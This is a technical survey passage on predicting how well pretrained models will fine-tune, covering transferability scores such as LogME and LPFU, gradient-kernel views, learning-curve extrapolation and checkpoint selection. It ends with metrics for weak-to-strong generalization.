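A linear probe finds v = 1 and is correct for every input. Full fine-tuning from v = 0 changes both v and b₁, but b₂ never changes because its gradient is proportional to x₂, which is 0 in every training example. With small steps, gradient descent keeps b₁² − v² at its initial value of 1, and training ends when v·b₁ = 1, so b₁ = 1.27 and v = 0.79. The model fits the training examples perfectly, but if x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, it predicts 0.79 instead of 1 because the head v has adapted to the larger b₁ while b₂ is still 1.

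If fine-tuning starts from the probe's solution, v = 1, there is no error to correct, so the weights don't change. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained a linear probe first and then fine-tuned the whole network. This averaged 85.7% accuracy on familiar data and 68.9% on unfamiliar data, better than either method alone. On a task with 17 classes of animals, starting from a probe reduced how far the features moved on average from 0.0188 to 0.0011 on familiar images, and from 0.0167 to 0.0009 on unfamiliar ones.

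The two ways of fine-tuning start from the same encoder, so a frozen-feature score gives the same prediction for both, but their accuracy on unfamiliar data differs by almost ten points. The effect of full fine-tuning also depends on the encoder, so it can change how candidates rank. On unfamiliar animals, full fine-tuning was less accurate than a probe with the better encoder (77.8% against 82.2%) but more accurate with the weaker one (71% against 66%). Full fine-tuning therefore cut the better encoder's lead from 16 points to 7, and a smaller lead might have disappeared.

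### Fine-tuning as a linear model on gradients

Movement of the features is less of a problem if one can predict it. For a small change in the network's weights from θ₀ to θ, the output is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Fine-tuning then acts like training a linear model, with the gradients ∇f(x; θ₀) as its features. For a network f(x) = v·g_B(x), the kernel matrix of these gradient features has the entries

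K(x, x′) = g_B(x) · g_B(x′) + ∇_B f(x) · ∇_B f(x′)

The first term is the similarity of the ordinary features, which is all that a frozen-feature score uses. The second comes from the encoder's weights and grows with the square of the head's weights. It is zero if the head starts at zero, so even in this approximation the result depends on how the user initialises the head.

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested the approximation on the language model RoBERTa-base, using 14 tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. On 12 of the tasks, regression with the gradient kernel reached at least 90% of the performance of actual fine-tuning.

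A kernel can match the final result of fine-tuning even if fine-tuning reaches it in a different way, so Malladi and colleagues also checked the approximation itself. They required the linearised model to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel to change little during training. Eight tasks passed consistently. The thresholds, which the researchers say they set by hand, are lenient.

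The approximation worked best when a prompt turned the task into filling in a blank, which is what RoBERTa learned in pretraining. For a sentiment task, the prompt might add "It was" and have the model choose between "great" and "terrible". On tasks where the kernel trailed fine-tuning by 3 points with a prompt, it trailed by up to 16 without one. On TREC, where the task is to classify questions by type, the prompt was just a colon. With 64 examples per class, the kernel reached 77.8% and fine-tuning reached 93.2%.

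Malladi and colleagues also prove that prompted fine-tuning follows the approximation in very wide networks if the pretrained model can already nearly solve the task, because it then needs to change only slightly. Even on a suitable task, though, a large learning rate can break the approximation. On a news classification task, the kernel did well, but the most accurate fine-tuning run used a larger learning rate and did not behave like a linear model.

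One could therefore compute LogME, KARE or alignment from gradient features. Label-gradient correlation already uses such features from one layer. A score of this kind should work best when labels are few and the target task is close to pretraining. It might also work for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small matrices added to the network's weights. If ordinary fine-tuning by gradient descent follows the approximation, LoRA of sufficiently high rank has nearly the same kernel. However, Malladi and colleagues compared the kernel with fine-tuning on one model at a time. Even if the kernel matches fine-tuning well for each model, the score could still rank models of similar accuracy in the wrong order.

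### LPFU: adding gradients to feature quality

In *On dataset transferability in medical image classification*, Juodelyte, Ferrante and colleagues (2024) built a score that uses gradients directly. They argue that a score based on feature quality alone would rank the target dataset as its own best source, because a model pretrained on it has the most suitable features. In practice, pretraining on larger and more varied data often works better. They class LogME, SFDA and NCTI as scores that model fine-tuning, but all three take their features from a frozen encoder.

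Their own score, LPFU, combines feature quality with a measure of how readily the encoder adapts:

1. For feature quality, learn a linear projection of the features that brings examples of the same class together. Then add up the probabilities that each example's five nearest neighbours give to its correct label.
2. For adaptability, take a loss that is low if images of the same class have closer features than images of different classes. Compute its gradients, and divide their size in the second convolutional layer by their size in the first.
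3. Rescale both values to run from 0 to 1 across the candidate pool, and multiply them.

The first layer mostly detects edges and usually changes little in fine-tuning, so it serves as a reference. A high ratio should mean that the network can easily learn new local patterns. The rescaling has a drawback, because the candidate with the lowest value on either measure always gets a score of 0, and adding a model to the pool can change the order of the others. (The paper's text calls the combination a sum, but its formula is a product.)

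Juodelyte and colleagues tested LPFU on ResNet-18 networks pretrained on 14 source datasets, with 11 medical target datasets of 100 training images per class. LPFU had the highest weighted tau on eight of the targets and averaged 0.52, compared with 0.41 for NLEEP and 0.34 for LogME. The gradient term improved the score on seven targets but made it worse on those where LPFU did badly. The differences in average rank between LPFU and NLEEP, LEEP, LogME and PARC were not statistically significant. Claßen and colleagues point out that the experiment used only one random subset of images for each target.

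LPFU failed on a second pool of models, nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet. Most of its correlations were negative, as were those of LEEP, NLEEP, PARC and NCTI. Juodelyte and colleagues then reversed these scores so that lower feature quality predicted better transfer. This gave LPFU an average tau of 0.26, but a user could not have known in advance to reverse the scores. LPFU may have failed because its gradient ratio depends on the size and shape of the first two layers, which differ between architectures.

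### 278 models that differ only in their random seed

Models in ordinary pools differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why one fine-tunes better than another. For *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers with the same architecture and data, varying only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and data order.

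The pretraining text is a set of geometric facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. It identifies the cities by number and does not give their locations, so a model has to infer the map. Fine-tuning teaches the model a new task, predicting the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In the training examples, all four cities are in the Americas or all four are elsewhere. The main test mixes the two groups and counts answers within 10 degrees as correct. Guessing gets 6% right, and always giving the most common angle gets 10%.

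The models' pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other, but their accuracy on the mixed examples after fine-tuning ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. For 216 of the 278 models, accuracy was at most 0.205, which Yang and Park treat as a failure to generalise. Chance in fine-tuning explains only a small part of this variation. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each, the pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variance. On unmixed examples, the median accuracy was 0.89, and models that failed the mixed test did as well as those that passed it.

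Yang and Park then looked for a way to predict these results from the pretrained model:

- Geometric summaries of the features, such as their effective number of dimensions or the distance between the two groups of cities, had correlations of at most 0.16 with accuracy on the mixed examples.
- Pretraining loss had a correlation of −0.41, but only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalised best.
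- A linear readout of the answer had a correlation of 0.32, and seven of its top 27 models were among the best 15.

The readout is a linear probe tested on held-out examples. Yang and Park ran 2,500 examples of the new task through each frozen model and used ridge regression to predict the angle from the hidden state just before the answer. They fitted the probe only on unmixed examples.

They also repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to the features of the fifth of the six layers. The readout's correlation with accuracy on the mixed examples rose to 0.64, so it explained about 41% of the variance, up from 10% under plain fine-tuning. This is strong evidence that feature movement weakens such predictions. Plain fine-tuning let a model with poor features reshape them to fit the training examples, but many such models could not learn the task under the penalty, and accuracy on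 unmixed examples then ranged from 0.10 to 0.86.

Further experiments confirmed that the features affect the outcome. Yang and Park trained two weak models to copy a strong model's fifth-layer features, and continued this training during fine-tuning. The two models' accuracy on the mixed examples rose from below 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.27. Copying the strong model's output probabilities had no such effect, which gives some reason to doubt scores based on outputs, such as LEEP, for this kind of prediction. Copying features also helped Pythia-160M, a small language model, whose accuracy on questions that combine two facts rose from 0.22 to 0.40.

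However, Yang and Park did not test LogME, the H-score or any other standard transferability score. Most of their geometric summaries ignore the new task's labels, so their low correlations are weak evidence against scores that use labels. The predictions also come only from the synthetic city models and concern examples unlike those used in fine-tuning. Tests on examples similar to the fine-tuning data would have shown much smaller differences between most of the models.

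### Longer pretraining and the learning rate

A model that is better before fine-tuning can be worse afterward. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints from different stages of pretraining OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of text. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, though, the final checkpoint did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% worse on ARC, a question-answering test, than the checkpoint at 2.3 trillion tokens. The researchers chose the best learning rate for each checkpoint. They found no such decline in the 7-billion-weight OLMo within the same 3 trillion tokens.

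One explanation is that models become more sensitive to changes in their weights as pretraining continues. In models with 15 to 90 million weights, longer pretraining increased the damage from adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights and from fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. A lower learning rate limits the damage but can leave the model worse at the new task.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace this sensitivity to the falling learning rate in pretraining. They argue that smaller steps let a model settle in regions where the loss has sharper curvature, so later changes to its weights do more harm. This may not fully explain the effect, because Springer and colleagues also saw it in small models whose learning rates had all fallen to zero. But longer pretraining also means more steps at low rates, so that finding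 is compatible with the learning-rate explanation.

Rofin and colleagues also fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights at different learning rates and compared runs at the same training loss. Higher learning rates rotated the features further from their original directions and lost more of the model's general abilities. In the first 100 steps on OLMo-1B, rotation grew roughly in proportion to step size, while the reduction in loss grew more slowly, so larger steps rotated the features further for the same reduction in loss.

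Frozen features don't show how sharply the loss curves around the encoder's weights or which learning rate the user will choose. PACTran includes a curvature term, but only for the head. Still, most of this evidence is about models forgetting general abilities, whereas transferability scores predict performance on the target task, and the decline on AlpacaEval was small.

### When to trust a frozen-feature score

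A frozen-feature score is most trustworthy when the user trains only a linear head, because the final model then uses the same features that were scored. The original LEEP results for nine ImageNet models fit this pattern. The score is next most trustworthy under light tuning that changes the features little. Small changes are more likely with a low learning rate, a head that starts from a linear probe, and a target task close to what the model learned in pretraining.

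Having few labels also favors frozen features. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which linear probes could beat full fine-tuning on very small samples, but full fine-tuning won on all 11 datasets once there were more than about 30 examples per class. Small samples also make the scores unstable, so it is worth computing them on several random subsets to see whether the ranking holds.

For full fine-tuning with plenty of labels, a score is more reliable among models with similar pretraining than in a pool that mixes masked autoencoders with models like DINO. A user who fine-tunes a shortlist can check whether fine-tuning improves the models by similar amounts by comparing each model's fine-tuned accuracy with its linear-probe accuracy. If the gains differ by more than the candidates' probe accuracies do, the ranking is unreliable, and the remaining computing time is better spent fine-tuning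 models that the score ranked lower.

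## Choosing a pretrained language model to fine-tune

The scores described so far mostly assume that each example has one feature vector and one class label, and text often fits neither assumption. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces a vector for every token. A 20-token sentence therefore has 240 vectors in a 12-layer model, and the user must decide which to score.

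Features usually come from the last layer, although it can specialise in the pretraining task, as happens in masked autoencoders for images. Averaging the layer's token vectors (mean pooling) gives one vector for the whole text. Another option is to use a single token's vector. BERT and similar encoders add a special start token to every text, and its vector can serve as a summary. In a model that reads from left to right, such as GPT-2, the first token's vector contains no information about the rest of the text, so the last token is the natural choice.

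Some tasks label every word, for example as part of a person's name or a place name. Each word then counts as one example, and its vector is the average of the vectors of its subword pieces. A few thousand sentences can supply tens of thousands of examples. LogME treats these examples as independent, but they carry less information than the same number of separate texts because neighbouring words share much of their context.

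### LogME on seven text encoders

Bassignana, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2022) ran the first broad test on text in *Evidence > Intuition*. Their candidates were BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and four encoders trained on tweets or on scientific, biomedical or clinical text. Six of the ten tasks involve classifying texts or relations within them, and four involve labelling every word. For each encoder, they trained a small head on frozen features and also fine-tuned the whole model, using five random seeds for each method. On the classification tasks, they tried mean pooling and the start token.

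LogME correlated positively with performance in 30 of the 32 combinations of task, pooling and training method. The average of the published weighted Kendall's tau values differs greatly between the two training methods.

| Tasks and features | Head only | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, mean pooling | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Classification, start token | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Labelling every word | 0.74 | 0.17 |

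LogME ranked DistilBERT first on all four word-labelling tasks. This was a reasonable choice with a frozen encoder, but after full fine-tuning DistilBERT came between fourth and sixth of the seven models. One possible reason is that a smaller network has less room to improve when training updates its encoder.

We can also use the published results to calculate regret, the gap between the chosen encoder's score and the best encoder's. With mean pooling and full fine-tuning, choosing the encoder with the highest LogME gives an average regret of 5.0 points, while always choosing RoBERTa gives 0.6. Almost half of LogME's regret comes from one task with only 200 training sentences, where results varied widely between seeds, but without that task the average is still 2.8 points. A user in 2022 had reason to try RoBERTa first, because it had already come first on every language task in the LogME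 paper.

Bassignana and colleagues instead compared LogME with 12 practitioners, whom they asked to rank the encoders for each task. The practitioners' weighted tau ranged from −0.54 to 1.00 and was negative three times as often as LogME's, which ranged from −0.20 to 1.00. This is decent evidence that LogME ranks a whole pool better than most experts, but it doesn't show whether LogME or the experts would have picked the better model. The paper's statement that LogME chose the better encoder in 71% of cases is too generous, because it treats a weighted tau of 0.41 as an ordinary one, as the LogME paper also does with its own weighted tau. In addition, 12 of the 32 combinations fell below 0.41.

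Two of the failures have plausible explanations. In SciERC, a task about relations in scientific text, the input marks the two related items with special tokens that the pretrained encoder has never seen, so its frozen features are a poor guide to what it will learn. In EWT, which labels grammatical relations, all seven fine-tuned encoders scored between 93 and 95, so there was almost no difference to rank them by. LEEP did poorly in preliminary tests, and the researchers suspect the cause was the large number of feature dimensions, which they used in place of source classes.

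Bai and colleagues later compared more scores in *How to Determine the Most Powerful Pre-trained Language Model without Brute Force Fine-tuning?* (2023). They surveyed existing methods and tested them on the GLUE tasks, where the H-score generally did well in both accuracy and computing time. They also noted that such methods were still difficult to apply to text generation.

### Extrapolating a learning curve

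Translation and summarization have no natural classes for class-based scores to use. Every training example may have a different output, and many other outputs would be equally good. One could treat each next token as a class label, but a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, most of them rare.

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, instead fine-tune each candidate on a little data and extrapolate. Their law for the test loss after fine-tuning on D examples is

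L(D) = B / (D_l + D^β) + E

E is the loss the model would reach with unlimited data, β determines how fast the loss falls, and B sets the scale. D_l, the "pre-learned data size", represents what the model learned about the task in pretraining.

Suppose β is 0.5 and D_l is 100. With 200 examples, D^β is about 14, so fine-tuning removes only 12% of the loss above E. Removing half of it takes 100² = 10,000 examples, the number at which D^β equals D_l. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the curve is almost flat at first, then steepens until it is nearly straight. Earlier laws had no D_l, so their curves could only become flatter as data increased.

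Lin and colleagues fine-tuned 30 models with 100 million to 7 billion weights on translation, summarisation and a mixture of instructions, using 200 to 1.6 million examples. Their law had an average fitting error of 0.007, compared with 0.036 for the earlier form, which has the same number of fitted parameters.

To choose a model, they use only the straight part of the curve:

1. Fine-tune each candidate on a subset of the data and record its test loss.
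2. Halve the subset and repeat, collecting at least three points.
3. Stop when a new point falls clearly off the straight line through the others, which indicates the flat part of the curve.
4. Extend the line to the full dataset, and choose the model with the lowest predicted loss.

Because each subset is half the size of the one before, the total computation is less than twice that of the first step. The table gives Pearson correlations with the results of full fine-tuning, averaged over the three datasets.

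| Largest subset | Extrapolated loss | Loss on the subset alone | Performance without training | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 of the data | 0.96 | 0.83 | −0.18 | −0.03 |
| 1/64 | 0.80 | 0.58 | −0.18 | −0.03 |
| 1/512 | 0.66 | 0.39 | −0.18 | −0.03 |

Extrapolation helps because learning curves can cross, as they did for encoders A and B. In one case, LaMini-GPT-124M, the smallest of four models, did worse than Cerebras-GPT-256M when fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples but was the best of the four when fine-tuned on the full dataset.

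How well a method's scores correlated with fine-tuned performance again did not reliably indicate how good a model it would choose. At 1/512 of the data, the model with the best performance before fine-tuning closed 80% of the gap between the worst and best candidates, the model with the lowest loss on the subset closed 77%, and the model chosen by extrapolation closed 95%.

The savings depend on having a very large dataset. A 1/512 subset of 1.6 million examples still has 3,200 examples. The same fraction of a 5,000-example dataset would have only ten, and all the measurements would probably lie on the flat part of the curve, where the researchers acknowledge that their method gets worse.

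*LENSLLM* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces D_l with a quantity computed from the network's gradients. It treats fine-tuning as linear in the weights, as in the gradient kernel described earlier, and calculates the squared error that would remain after t steps of training. This is an odd replacement, because the formula gives a lower test loss when the remaining error is larger and the other parameters stay the same. But the method also fits t to the measured losses, and the remaining error shrinks from its initial value towards zero as t grows, so in practice it may act much like a fitted D_l.

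On 14 models and three datasets, LensLLM's predictions correlated slightly better with fine-tuned performance than the rectified law's did (0.78, 0.83 and 0.86, compared with 0.75, 0.80 and 0.84). Its errors in predicting the loss were about a quarter as large, but smaller errors do not necessarily improve the ranking, because an error shared by all candidates does not affect their order. LensLLM used between 11% and 23% of the computation needed to fine-tune every model fully. The paper does not report how much computation the rectified law used, so it is unclear whether the small gain in correlation justifies computing gradients.

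### Forecasting what training will do to one model

Often the model is already chosen, and only the dataset or training settings remain to be decided. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts a fine-tuning run's final score from 24 measurements. Fourteen describe the dataset, such as its size, its share of near-duplicates and how poorly the model predicts its text. The other ten come from the first 100 training steps, such as how steadily the loss falls and how much it rises when the weights are perturbed. A set of decision trees trained on finished runs makes the prediction.

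The main experiment used more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with low-rank adaptation, each scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) on 370 held-out runs.

| Prediction from | Error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating the loss of the first 100 steps | 7.43 |
| Dataset measurements only | 3.50 |
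| Training measurements only | 3.38 |
| Results of smaller models (ProxyLM) | 2.11 |
| All 24 measurements | 1.47 |

The scores of these runs varied widely. The reported errors and shares of explained variance imply a standard deviation of around 15 points, and one run scored 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Much of TuneAhead's success therefore comes from recognising runs that go badly wrong. An error of 1.47 points is small compared with this spread, but it may exceed the difference between two sensible choices of settings.

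Used as a filter, TuneAhead would have selected 36% of the held-out runs for full training, including 94.5% of those that scored above 55%. Luo and colleagues estimate that this would save 58% of the computation, after accounting for the 100-step tests. That figure excludes the runs used to train the predictor. If there were about 930 of them, a user would have to screen roughly 1,600 new runs before the method saved any computation overall. The predictor also needs finished runs from each new model. Its error was 5.02 points with 400 runs of Llama-3-8B and 3.75 points with 450 runs of Qwen2-0.5B.

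Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families*, try to avoid this by learning from other models. They make four copies of a checkpoint and train each for eight steps on 32 examples of a different synthetic task, such as combining two rules or adding up a table. They then measure how much the training changed each copy's ability to predict held-out text in mathematics, code, science, reading and general prose. A predictor uses the resulting 20 changes to estimate how the checkpoint would respond to eight steps of training on real data from one of four subjects. The predictor is trained on three other model families whose responses to the real data are already known.

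Predictions for two further models, GLM-4-9B and Granite-3.1-8B, were fixed before the real updates were run. The predictions based on the test updates had errors of 0.71 and 0.54, in units of the standard deviation among the three original families. Those based on the models' current abilities had errors of 1.34 and 1.17.

The comparison with current abilities makes the method look better than it is. Among the three original families, the test updates gave an error of 7.77, while predicting the average response of the other two families gave 7.90. The final tests did not include this average, but they did include an average over other families at the same stage of training. The same-stage average had larger errors than the test updates (0.94 and 0.69), but it was slightly better on both models at choosing the most useful of the four subjects to train on.

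Another problem is that the four test updates take 32 training steps, as many as trying all four real updates. The method can save training only if a user has more than four candidates or wants to predict longer runs, and Liu and colleagues tested no runs longer than 16 steps.

### STS: how much other abilities will change

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's internal vectors as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number often corresponds to a recognisable concept. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, use such lists to compute a score called STS without any fine-tuning:

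1. Give the model questions from the planned training data, with and without two worked answers in the prompt. Find the 100 numbers in the autoencoder's list that change most.
2. For each other subject, measure how active these 100 numbers are. In a second version, measure how much they change when the prompt includes five worked answers from that subject.

The first step assumes that putting worked answers in a prompt has a similar effect to training on them. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 817 mathematics problems, 57 of the 100 numbers found this way were also among the 100 that changed most in fine-tuning.

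STS predicts how much one model's accuracy will change on subjects other than the one used for training, but not whether it will rise or fall. It does not rank models or predict success on the training task. After training on the mathematics problems, nearly all the changes on other subjects were losses. For example, Qwen's accuracy on a separate mathematics test rose from 74.7% to 81.3%, but its accuracy on engineering questions fell by 9.8 points.

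Across subjects, STS correlated with the size of the change at 0.77 to 0.81 for the second version on three models, and at 0.60 to 0.90 for the first. For Qwen, the similarity between each subject and the training data had a correlation of only 0.11 with the size of the change, so the 100 selected numbers seem to matter. However, the researchers tested only the subjects with the largest and smallest changes out of 14, and leaving out the middle tends to raise a correlation. Engineering also had the largest loss in all three models, so a user could have guessed the most vulnerable subject from one earlier run.

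STS can help decide which extra data to add. Zhang and colleagues mixed in 220 engineering and law examples in proportion to each subject's STS, which balanced performance on the two subjects but lowered the mathematics test score by 1.2 points. STS predicted the changes poorly for reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards instead of worked answers. It did well when the researchers replaced the numbers predicted to change with those that actually had, but finding the latter requires training the model first.

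### Choosing among versions of the same model

The developer of a language model must also choose which of several pretrained versions to release or fine-tune. Pretraining loss is the obvious guide because developers already measure it. They usually express it as perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better.

In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained 50 versions of a model with a billion weights. Each version started from the same model and was trained on another 100 billion tokens, but with different objectives, mixtures of sources or filtering. They then fine-tuned every version and measured how often each indicator could be used to predict which of two versions would perform better after fine-tuning.

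| Indicator | Commonsense reasoning | Questions with retrieved passages | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on the next token | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on missing spans of text | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Few-shot accuracy with retrieved passages | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Learned combination of five indicators | 75% | 73% | 75% |

Choosing the version with the lower next-token perplexity did worse than chance, and choosing the one with the *higher* perplexity would have been right 62 to 67% of the time. This is probably because the versions were trained on different objectives. Some learned to fill in missing spans, which can make a model worse at predicting the next token but better after fine-tuning. The result is therefore evidence against comparing perplexity across objectives, but weaker evidence against comparing it between versions that share one.

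Few-shot accuracy, measured with a few solved examples in the prompt, was the best single indicator overall, but few-shot accuracy on the task of interest was not always the best predictor for that task. For example, accuracy with retrieved passages predicted fine-tuned commonsense reasoning better than few-shot accuracy on commonsense reasoning did (70% against 57%). The learned combination was wrong about a quarter of the time, mostly for versions with similar results, and it needed fine-tuned results from 30 other versions.

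These versions are separate branches, not successive checkpoints of one run. Lower pretraining loss can also be a poor guide to fine-tuning within a single run. For example, OLMo-1B checkpoints became harder to fine-tune late in pretraining.

Munn and Wei (2024), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, propose a criterion that looks beyond the loss at the checkpoint itself. They define its free energy on a target task with m examples as

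F = −log ∫ exp(−m·K(w)) · φ(w) dw

where K(w) is the test loss on the target task, φ is a prior, and the integral covers only weights near the checkpoint. A low free energy means that many nearby settings of the weights do well on the task. This is a local form of the evidence behind LogME, except that it averages over encoders and freezes the head.

For a large number of examples m, F is approximately m·K* + λ·log m. K* is the lowest target loss near the checkpoint, and λ measures how quickly the loss rises around that point, so a low λ means a broad region of good weights. With 1,000 examples, log m is about 6.9, so two checkpoints have about the same F if one has a λ that is lower by 10 and a K* that is higher by 0.069.

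Computing the free energy F requires target data, which a developer may not have during pretraining. Munn and Wei therefore also define it on the pretraining data and prove that this version bounds the one for the target task, under conditions on how far the two distributions differ. In their experiments, they varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum of pretraining. During fine-tuning, they used a smaller learning rate for the encoder than for the head, which keeps the weights near the checkpoint, as the theory assumes. Final checkpoints with lower pretraining free energy had higher accuracy after fine-tuning, and the correlation was stronger than for the other pretraining measures they compared. But this version ranks checkpoints in the same order for every target task, so it can identify a generally adaptable checkpoint but not the best one for a particular use.

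### What each method needs

| Method | What it predicts | Data | Computation for each candidate | Earlier results needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogME | Which encoder is best | Examples with class labels | One forward pass, then under a minute | None |
| Rectified scaling law, LensLLM | Which generative model is best | Inputs with target outputs | Fine-tuning on several subsets | None |
| TuneAhead | Final score of one model on a dataset with given settings | The training dataset | 100 training steps | Hundreds of finished runs |
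| Test updates | Response to one more short update | Four synthetic tasks and held-out texts | 32 training steps and repeated evaluation | Responses of other model families |
| STS | Size of changes in other subjects | A few worked answers for each subject | Forward passes | A trained sparse autoencoder |
| Few-shot accuracy | Which pretrained version is better | A test set and a few solved examples | Forward passes | None |
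| Pretraining free energy | Which checkpoint adapts best in general | Pretraining data only | Repeated estimates of the loss around the checkpoint | None |

Extrapolating a learning curve is the best-supported method for choosing a generative model to fine-tune on a large dataset. With only a few thousand examples, fine-tuning every plausible candidate may take little more computing than producing the curve. For an encoder with a fixed set of labels, LogME is quick enough to be worth computing, but the shortlist should also include a strong default, as RoBERTa was in 2022. The largest language models in these tests had about nine billion weights, so it is uncertain how well any of the methods would work on much larger ones.

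## What determines a strong model's gain from weak labels

The scores described so far use labels that are assumed to be correct. In weak-to-strong training, the labels come from a model that is worse at the task than the model learning from them could be. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this set-up at OpenAI to study a future problem: people may have to train AI systems on tasks where the systems are more capable than their trainers, so some of the trainers' labels will be wrong. Each experiment compares three models:

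- **Weak supervisor:** a small pretrained model, fine-tuned on true labels, which then labels a new set of examples.
- **Strong student:** a larger pretrained model, fine-tuned on the supervisor's labels.
- **Strong ceiling:** the same larger model, fine-tuned on true labels instead.

One might expect the student to learn the supervisor's mistakes along with the task. But Burns and colleagues tested pretrained models from the GPT-4 family and found that students almost always did better than their supervisors. They measured the improvement by the performance gap recovered:

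performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

When a strong model (the student) trains on labels from a weaker one (the supervisor), its gain can be measured as the share of the performance gap it recovers. This share is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would have with true labels. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the smallest supervisors but over 40% when the two models were close in size. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered about 10%.

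Training a strong model on a weak model's labels is an imperfect analogy for human supervision. Burns and colleagues point out that future models may be much better at imitating people than their student models were at imitating small models. The pretraining text also probably contained material similar to the test tasks, which would make the student models' knowledge easier to bring out.

### When the gap is small

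The performance gap recovered is a ratio of two differences, so it becomes unstable when the supervisor is almost as good as the ceiling. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained the language model Qwen-14B on science questions with labels from two supervisors.

| Supervisor | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | Ceiling accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
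| GPT-2 | 64.7% | 77.9% | 93.4% | 46% |
| Qwen-1.8B | 83.8% | 88.1% | 93.4% | 45% |

The two ratios are nearly equal, but the student gained 13.2 points over GPT-2 and only 4.3 over Qwen-1.8B. One extra point of student accuracy would raise the ratio by 3.5 percentage points with GPT-2 and by 10.4 with Qwen-1.8B. With 1,000 test questions, an accuracy of 88% has a standard error of about one point, so chance could easily move the Qwen-1.8B ratio by ten percentage points.

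The ratio is meaningless when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is almost zero. The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models on 25 datasets and had to exclude four because supervisor, student and ceiling all had an AUROC above 0.999. Anyone forecasting "large gains" therefore needs to specify whether they mean the share of the gap recovered or the gain in points.

### Why the student's own score is not enough

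A transferability score computed for the student with true labels estimates the ceiling. A higher ceiling leaves more room for improvement but doesn't determine how much the student will improve. In an example with frozen features, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an older image network, to label 40,000 ImageNet photographs, then used those labels to train linear probes on two DINO encoders.

| Student's encoder | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | Ceiling accuracy | Gain | Gap recovered |
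|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 points | 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 points | 42% |

A score that correctly predicted the ceilings would have identified the better student here, but it would have ranked the gaps recovered in the wrong order.

The gain also depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on features from a single language model. The supervisor could use only some of these features and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce every one of the supervisor's predictions. It barely improved on them. When the researchers instead trained the student on true labels, with enough flipped at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, it did much better than its labels. The student, the task and the label accuracy were the same in both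 cases, so the difference came from whether the student's features could reproduce the errors.

They found the same effect with full fine-tuning. When they wrote the supervisor's answer into every prompt, which made it trivially easy to copy, the average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

### The part of the labels that the supervisor misses

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this idea into a formula. They assume that both models train a linear head on fixed features with squared error and a penalty on large weights. Let y be the list of true labels for the n examples that the student trains on. For each model, they define a matrix

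P = (K/n) · (K/n + (β + γ)I)⁻¹

where K is the kernel matrix of the model's main features, β is the strength of the penalty, and γ is an additional effective penalty explained below. Multiplying a list of labels by P gives the part of it that a head on those features can learn. As in the formula of Jacot and colleagues, P keeps a fraction of the labels in each direction, here with β + γ as the threshold. Without a penalty it keeps all of it, and P is an ordinary projection: Py is the list of predictions from the best linear head.

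With P_w for the weak supervisor and P_s for the strong student, the result follows in four steps:

1. The supervisor learns P_w·y and misses the rest, (I − P_w)y.
2. The student trains on P_w·y instead of y, and learns P_s·P_w·y.
3. The ceiling trains on y and learns P_s·y.
4. The difference between the ceiling's predictions and the student's is therefore P_s(I − P_w)y.

The mean squared difference between the two models' predictions on new data, which Xue and colleagues call the prediction gap, is thus approximately

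prediction gap ≈ (1/n) · ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖²

The matrix I − P_w isolates what the supervisor's features cannot express, and P_s keeps the part of this that the student's features can express. The prediction gap is therefore the part of the label that the student could have learned from true labels but not from the supervisor's labels.

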